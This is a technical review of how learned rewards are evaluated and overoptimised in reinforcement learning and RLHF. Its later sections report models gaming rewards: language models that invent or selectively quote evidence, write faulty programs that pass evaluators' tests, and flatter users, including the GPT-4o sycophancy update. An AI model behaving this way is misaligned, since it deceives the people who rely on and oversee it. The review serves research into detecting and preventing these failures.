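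Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a related count, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks some trajectories, a program ranks the same trajectories by their return under the reward, and

TAC = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a reversed ranking.

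In the delivery robot example, runs B, A and C have learned returns of 8, 6 and 4, and a person ranks them in the same order, so P = 3, Q = 0 and TAC = 1. A fourth run spends 50 steps in the mud and never delivers. The person ranks it last, but its learned return of 25 is the highest. The two rankings disagree on all three new pairs, so with this run included, P = 3, Q = 3 and TAC = 0.

Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the Reacher reward's 97% would become 0.94. TAC has the same limitations as accuracy, but it can also compare options with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a reward gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten gets an average reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than the parked car, though most people would rather the car stayed parked. This is the only disagreement among the six pairs that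 these four options form, so TAC is still 0.67.

TAC doesn't require the true reward. Potential shaping doesn't change a reward's TAC if the runs go on forever and the compared options start from the same distribution of states. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that show different kinds of behaviour, such as those of agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small grid world, TAC scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with those based on 1,200. They then asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of hand-written rewards for this world. The practitioners chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw each reward's TAC.

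In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning the eight weights of a Lunar Lander reward to match an expert's preferences. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time when trained on rewards from the six people who saw TAC, and 20% of the time when trained on rewards from the five who saw only the returns. But the standard error of the second figure is also 20 points. This is possible only if one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four failed almost completely, so one more success would have doubled the group's average.

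The same paper turns TAC into a loss for fitting a reward:

1 − average of y tanh( α [Ĝ(τ₁) − Ĝ(τ₂)] )

where y is 1 if the labeller chose τ₁ and −1 if the labeller chose τ₂, and α sets how quickly the tanh levels off. A single wrong label can raise its own term to at most 2, while the Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, this produced a much larger reward for progress along the track and cut the average lap from 278 to 271 seconds. But on human labels for Hopper, agents reached a true return of 1,011 with the new loss and 991 with the Bradley–Terry loss, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward. Fitting the reward for agreement with people did not close that gap.

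### EPIC distance

When the true reward is known, as in a simulation, a program can compare it with the learned one directly. Subtracting one from the other would not work, because rewards that differ only by potential shaping or scale favour the same policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first step, canonicalisation, removes the shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

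C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′) ]

The expectation E averages over random states S and S′ and random actions A.

In the gate example, shaping added 4 points for arriving at the gate and subtracted 4 for leaving it. Suppose each random state is equally likely to be the depot, the gate, the door or the box, and γ is 1. For the step from the depot to the gate, shaping adds 4 to the first term. On average, it adds −3 for a jump from the gate to a random state, 1 for a jump from the depot to a random state, and 0 for a jump between two random states. The total is 4 − 3 − 1 − 0 = 0, so the shaping cancels out.

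The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

EPIC distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.98 gives 0.1, and a correlation of −1 gives 1.

EPIC comes with a guarantee. If the agent finds the best policy for the learned reward, its loss in true return is at most

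16 K ‖r‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖r‖₂ is the typical size of the true rewards. K is a coverage ratio like C(π) in the offline bounds, here comparing the best policies with the coverage distribution. The bound is loose. With rewards of size 1, γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.01, it limits the loss to 16 points at K = 1 but only to 320 at K = 20. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 200.

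Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC's predictions in a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards and trained new agents on each, both in this maze and in a second one with the wall moved. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return, same maze | True return, wall moved |
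|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true step rewards | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, those with a small distance produced good agents in both mazes. But Mirage had a smaller distance than any of them when measured on random movement, which rarely reaches the remote spot. Its distance was even smaller on an expert's runs, at 0.00005. The error showed up only on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which often gets around the wall and then strays from the goal.

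Canonicalisation also has a weakness, because it evaluates the learned reward on impossible steps, such as a jump from the depot straight to the door, where no label has constrained it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for this and proposes a variant, DARD, that draws the next states from the environment's own transitions.

For tasks outside simulation, Gleave and colleagues suggest computing the distances between several learned rewards instead, and trusting the largest group that agree. But rewards fitted to similar data can share an error. In the feeding task, for example, if the training data only showed the spoon approaching from the front, every network might learn to reward moving it past the mouth.

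### STARC metrics

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the rewards. Rewards can be large even where all policies earn nearly the same return, so a small EPIC distance still allows the agent to lose most of what is at stake. Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison). One version replaces the reward of each action with

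E[ r(s, a, S′) + γ V(S′) ] − V(s)

where S′ is the next state in the real environment and V is the expected return of a fixed reference policy. This is the action's advantage over the reference policy, so it also removes potential shaping. The program then divides each converted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the two.

The distance *d* is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

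J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (J_max − J_min) × d

where J is the true expected return, J_max and J_min are its highest and lowest possible values, and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of STARC. Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse, that some pair of policies loses at least a fixed multiple of (J_max − J_min) × *d*. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small loss in the worst case. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

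The worst case may never arise in training, though. An exaggerated penalty for mud can increase the distance, but it does no harm to a robot that drives around the mud anyway. STARC also doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version scaled from 0 to 1, where 0 means two rewards rank policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and nearly all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5.

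On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, this kind of distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss in true return, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimating it in a continuous environment is harder. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale where a fully opposite reward is at 2, because noise in the estimates always adds to the distance. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly, with a random reward at 1.38 and the negated reward at 1.71. They can therefore help compare candidate rewards, but they can't establish that a particular reward is accurate.

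### Accurate rewards that train language models slowly

For language models, the usual measure is how accurately the reward ranks better answers above worse ones on a benchmark of prompts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even perfect accuracy does not ensure effective training. Policy-gradient training, the standard method, makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average for that prompt. If all the answers the model is likely to write get nearly the same reward, training hardly changes the model.

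The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the variance of the learned reward over the current policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

and this holds for both the learned and the true reward. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. If they score 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25. If they score 0.50 and 0.52, the variance is 0.0001 and the minimum time is about 14 times as long, although both rewards rank the answers correctly. (Multiplying every reward by 50 would remove the difference in this example, so comparisons between reward models need a common scale.)

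The theory was tested by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A separate, high-quality reward model served as the true reward and supplied the labels. Five rewards were learned from different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from an existing data set. A sixth was the true reward, altered to shrink the differences between answers' scores without changing their ranking.

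| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from the data set's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one learned reward raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the data set. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six rewards, one of which Razin and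 colleagues had designed to be accurate and flat, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy matters more with longer training, because the true reward can start to fall.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model. Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public rewards, and the best reward differed from model to model. One reward had the highest variance for every model and rose the most in training, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

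### What benchmarks predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models' benchmark accuracy with their performance in two uses. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. One of the uses is best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, with no training involved. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N results when N was 16.

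The benchmark was much less informative about training. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 of the reward models. Very low scores did indicate poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some top-scoring reward models barely improved the language model. They had started from a different base model than the one in training, or had learned from different prompts.

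Earlier benchmarks did no better. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out reasons for their verdicts. Their accuracy on one benchmark correlated with training results at only 0.37, while a score that also takes the reasons into account reached 0.95. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would make any correlation hard to detect. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and training results than those of other benchmarks.

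### Two scorers for software agents

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in agents that fix bugs in real software. Its scorers learned from attempts labelled pass or fail by running tests, and they read a complete attempt and estimate the probability that it solved the problem. Using two early scorers to pick the best of several attempts gave similar gains, 4.7% and 4.5%. When the scorers were used as training rewards, the agent improved smoothly with the first, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

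Picking the highest-scoring attempt tests only the top of the ranking. Suppose two of four attempts are correct. One scorer gives the correct ones 0.9 and 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3 and 0.2. Another gives the correct ones 0.9 and 0.1 and the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.5. Both give their highest score to a correct attempt. But if training encourages every attempt that scores above the group's average and discourages the rest, training on the second scorer encourages a wrong attempt (0.6, against an average of 0.525) and discourages a correct one (0.1).

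AUC, the chance that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one, detects this. In the example, it is 1 for the first scorer and 0.5, no better than guessing, for the second. The AUCs of Shum and colleagues' two scorers differed by 0.095. The first of these was also about three times better calibrated, meaning that its scores were closer to the actual share of correct attempts. Calibration can change greatly with little effect on the success rate from picking the best attempt. When Shum and colleagues changed the ratio of correct to wrong attempts in a scorer's training data from 2:1 to 1:8, the calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.54, but the success rate from picking the best of 32 attempts fell only from 71.0% to 70.6%.

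Their final scorer, SWE-RM, did well on all three measures. Using it to choose among attempts raised one agent's success rate on 500 test problems from 51.6% to 62.0%, and a stronger agent's from 67.0% to 74.6%. In training, they added its score, between 0 and 1, to a reward based on running the tests. The resulting agent solved 54.8% of the problems, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone (a difference of 15 problems). Adding the score this way limits the harm the scorer can do. An attempt that passes the tests earns between 1 and 2 and one that fails earns at most 1, so a failed attempt can never earn more than a successful one.

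With the scorer as the only reward, the agent learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower success rate than with the scorer and test results combined. On a second set of problems, it solved 20.4%, about the same as with test results alone (20.0%). An agent trained on a poorly calibrated scorer solved 12.0%, but that scorer also had a lower AUC, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the worse result.

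### Which measure for which use

Accuracy is the right thing to measure when the reward will be used to choose among finished trajectories. The candidates come from a known policy, so people can label a sample of them and count how often the reward's top choice is a good one. Calibration and the margin by which the top choice outscores the rest don't matter, but the number of candidates does. Scorers that Shum and colleagues trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could choose worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single wrong candidate with a very high score can be chosen over all the correct ones. The test should therefore use as many candidates as the real application.

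Training a policy also requires the reward to separate ordinary trajectories from one another. Accuracy or AUC, together with reward variance, can show whether it does, when measured on trajectories from the policy about to be trained. Poor values are a good reason not to start training. The measurements go out of date as the policy's behaviour changes, so even good values predict only the early part of training. In a simulation, EPIC with broad coverage or STARC can also check the reward on behaviour that the current policy doesn't show.

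TAC is the most practical option when only people can judge, but its value depends on including trajectories like the run through the mud. Ranking more ordinary deliveries would not help. Searching for trajectories with high learned return, as Bakshi and Bose did with a planner, can find some of these before training begins. A person can then rank them alongside the ordinary ones.

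## Language models: what happens as optimisation increases

Researchers have tested how accurate learned rewards remain late in training by optimising language models increasingly hard against frozen rewards and tracking the true reward.

A language model's response is a trajectory in the same sense as a robot's run. The state is the text so far, each token is an action that adds to it, and the trajectory ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. Someone who rates a response, or prefers it to another, is therefore labelling a whole trajectory.

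Unlike the return in the yard, the return for text depends only on the final state. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this is because the final state is the complete response. El Asri and colleagues objected to giving the whole score at the last step because very different dialogues could finish in the same state. Two different responses never finish in the same state, so developers can give the reward model's score at the end without dividing it among the words.

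### A gold model in place of people

Tracking the true reward throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had fitted to human preferences for an earlier project. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true reward.

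A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and a program marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave 100,000 noise-free comparisons. The researchers trained reward models smaller than the gold model, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and held out the rest for testing. They then froze each reward model, optimised the language model against it, and scored the results with the gold model.

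They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In both cases, they measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking from 1,000 responses gives a KL of 5.9, and picking from 60,000 gives 10.0.

### The two curves and their peaks

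The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d = √KL, and let R be the average gain in gold score over the initial policy. The curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are fitted separately for each method and depend on the reward model. The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values into the curves gives the height of each peak.

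| | Best of n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain back to zero at d = | α/β | e^(α/β) |

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take a KL of 25, or roughly 200 billion samples, which is too many to reach by accident. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because training can continue.

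Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated less well.

Both curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", of 10 responses, the one with the highest learned reward was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, about a tornado, had a much higher learned reward but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55.

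Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the labelled data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the data, the learned reward may keep rising with length after extra length has stopped helping, just as the feeding robot's reward kept rising past the mouth. Random noise in the learned reward can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose learned reward is 4 points above average then has an expected gold score 2 points above average. However far optimisation goes, the expected gold score rises by half as much as the learned reward, so it never falls.

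Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that the average true reward from best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point as n increases. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose a response is good if its learned reward is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. A single response is then good 49% of the time, the best of 5 is good 92% of the time, the best of 1,000 about 10% of the time, and the best of 100,000 almost always, so there are two turning points. The theorem holds if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the learned reward increases, which seems to be roughly what happened in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

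### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, the peak was higher and came after more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, while β was smaller for larger models. The peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1.

The amount of data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score, and repeating old ones was no substitute. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons lowered the held-out loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

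A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher score. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between learned and gold scores was about the same. The larger policy therefore did not exploit the reward model any faster. The comparison covers only two policies, both very small by 2026 standards, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

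A KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL from the reward, did not raise the peak gold score. At any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. This result may depend on the training settings.

KL is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, since a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal learned reward instead, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

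The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts the value of fresh labels. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The new labels therefore add βd log k. With β = 0.4, d = 4.5 and k = 4 stages, they would add about 2.5 points. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because otherwise the gain would grow without limit.

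### The same test with human labels

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) repeated the test with preferences from 16 crowdworkers, who also judged the final models. As the learned reward rose, they preferred the trained models' responses to a reference model's more often at first and then less often, as in the earlier test.

When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the labels and the final judgments, performance did not fall as optimisation increased. In that setup, picking the best of 1,024 responses scored much better than reinforcement learning, although people ranked reinforcement learning higher. Yet this GPT-4 labeller agreed with the majority of human labellers about as often as another person did. The main difference was that the human labels varied much more. When the researchers used 13 simulated labellers and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, performance did fall as optimisation increased.

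Inconsistent labels therefore seem to make overoptimisation worse, but it can also occur without them, as it did with the perfectly consistent gold model of Gao and colleagues. If a simulated judge's scores do not fall as optimisation increases, that is weak evidence that human ratings would not fall either.

### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a huge pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Labellers compare M pairs from the pool, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. If the policy's KL from the initial policy is at most K, its gain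 in expected true reward is at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

This limit holds no matter how the reward is fitted. The proof gives one bound for the KL and another for the data, and the smaller one applies.

The KL bound uses a general inequality that relates KL to averages. For normally distributed rewards and any positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This agrees with the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain grows roughly in proportion to √KL.

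The data bound holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the labels identify the best of the relevant responses they cover. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N). The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of ignoring the labels.

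Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.01. With 300,000 comparisons, 1 + 2pM is 6,001 and its logarithm is 8.7, so the data limit the gain to √17.4, or about 4.2. With 3,000,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 11.0 and the limit is about 4.7. Ten times as many labels therefore raise the limit by only about an eighth. They also raise the largest useful KL from 8.7 to 11.0, which for best-of-n sampling means increasing n from about 16,000 to about 163,000.

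Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large, even with noisy Bradley–Terry labels. The ceiling limits how far the true reward can rise, but it doesn't imply that the true reward must fall afterwards. In their model, the true reward would never fall if the learned reward equalled each response's expected true reward given the labels. The fall in real experiments comes from reward models that give overconfident scores to responses they have little data on.

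Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the gold model's comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, picked the best of n by learned reward, and recorded the highest average gold score for any n.

For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a line in log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell them apart. A line in √M explained 80%, and a line in M explained 57%. With noise-free labels, √(log M) fit better than log M for the two larger reward models, by a small but statistically significant margin. The choice between them makes little practical difference. If both lines agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the next tenfold increase adds 30% of the gain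 between those points under √(log M) and 37% under log M.

The link between the theorem and the experiment is loose, though. None of the test responses appeared in any training comparison, so the theorem taken literally would predict no gain. The reward models gained because they generalised to new prompts, which the theory represents only through the number p. The researchers didn't measure p, and they estimated the slope of each line from the data. Gold scores were also not quite normally distributed on the four prompts they examined. The experiment supports slow growth with the number of comparisons, but developers can't yet use it to decide what KL to allow. It also involved no human labels and no policy training, although an idealised version of reinforcement learning, which reweighted the sampled responses, gave almost the same results.

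### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the rule used earlier for the drawer-opening robot: under a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy π multiplies each response's probability under the initial policy π₀ by exp(reward/λ) and rescales. Solving for the reward of response *y* gives

r(y) = λ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + constant

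The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when a labeller compares two of them. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fits the policy directly to the preferences, so the policy also serves as the reward model.

Overoptimisation also occurs in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of λ. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As KL increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell. In runs that allowed a large KL, it peaked after about a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline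 when trained with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both fitted these results well, so the single peak is better established than its exact shape. Among models of the same size, the implied reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had no visible relationship with summary quality.

These methods don't send newly generated responses to a reward model that might overrate them, but their performance can still decline because the loss depends only on the responses in the labelled pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely at first, and labellers are evenly split between the first two. The loss is lowest whenever those two are equally likely. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% minimise the loss, but so do 1%, 1% and 98%, even though nobody has judged the third response. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues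 found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

Developers limit KL divergence to keep the policy near responses that the reward model can score accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

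Suppose a policy behaves normally, except that it raises the chance of a learned reward above some threshold t to c/t. These rare responses add at least about c to the average learned reward. If P(t) is the original chance of exceeding t, the KL is about

(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(t) )

Let c = 10 and P(t) = 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. At t = 1,000, the policy produces the extreme responses 1% of the time, and the KL is only 0.16. At t = 100,000, these figures fall to 0.01% and 0.0025. The average learned reward rises by at least 10 in both cases, while almost every response stays the same. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes. With a standard normal distribution, the same change to the policy at t = 1,000 would need a KL of about 5,000.

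The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary text written by a language model looked roughly normal, and the scores of random tokens were mostly consistent with light tails. When they searched for text with an extreme score, the best they found scored only 1.9 points above average. That text was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by 0.02 while producing a KL divergence of 13.

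Light-tailed errors alone do not make a reward safe. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty makes the true reward rise without limit. The true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent, because the features that make a reward model overrate a response, such as excessive length, can also make the response worse.

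### What a gold model cannot show about people

The gold model scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge as an answer to the riddle, and in these experiments its scores define which answer is better. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their design is that it measures how the learned reward departs from the labels, but not how those labels differ from what people want.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured that second gap. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The question-answering rewards came from human judgments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The researchers then asked people to decide whether the models' outputs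 were correct, with 3 minutes per answer and 10 minutes per program.

| Task | Rise in human approval, percentage points | Human error rate before training | Human error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward fitted to this task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward fitted to general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Wen and colleagues could detect this only because they knew the correct answers. A gold model fitted to the evaluators' approval would have shown an improvement. People with more time would presumably have caught more errors, but most preference labels also come from people in a hurry.

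People may also reward agreement with the user too much. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when optimisation increases such agreement. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing responses score 0.5 points higher than correcting ones. With a KL penalty of weight λ = 1, the best policy agrees 29% of the time. Weakening the penalty to λ = 0.5 raises this to 40%, and λ = 0.25 raises it to 65%. A small bias in the labels can therefore become a large one in the policy, even if the reward is fitted without error.

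To see how common such biases are, they took questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer, and had a language model write 64 responses that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user for each question. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger number of samples increased sycophancy, while on the others it made sycophancy less common.

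Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because that person is likely to hold the mistaken belief. They did not test this, but chatbot users who click a thumbs-up button are rating responses to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company used such ratings to train an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

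OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects.

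Results on the standard evaluations looked good before the release, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the update's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

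The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so it shared any bias in them, as would a gold model fitted to those ratings. OpenAI's account gives no indication that users' ratings fell during training, so the update may not have overoptimised them. OpenAI blamed the mistake on focusing too much on short-term feedback, and a rating given seconds after reading a response can't reflect how the advice later affects someone who follows it.

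## Tested remedies for exploited rewards

Most tested remedies address only rewards that are wrong about behaviour nobody has labelled. Some label that behaviour, some correct the reward, and others keep the agent away from unfamiliar behaviour. No method of fitting or optimising a reward can correct ratings that measure the wrong thing, as users' ratings of GPT-4o may have done.

### Labelling the agent's newest behaviour

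An agent can exploit an error in the reward only by producing the behaviour that the reward overrates, so people who label its latest runs see that behaviour. In the delivery example, the robot earned a reward of 25 by staying in the mud for 50 steps at 0.5 per step. A labeller who compares this run with run B, a delivery worth 8, picks the delivery, and that choice adds 17 to the Bradley–Terry loss. Lowering the value of mud to 0.1 per step reduces that loss to 0.05.

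One label may not be enough. At 0.1 per step, 100 steps in mud still earn more than the delivery, so if runs can last that long, the next agent stays in the mud longer and its runs need labels too. New labels protect an agent only while the labeling continues, which is why some agents that Ibarz et al. and McKinney et al. trained from scratch on a frozen final reward did so badly.

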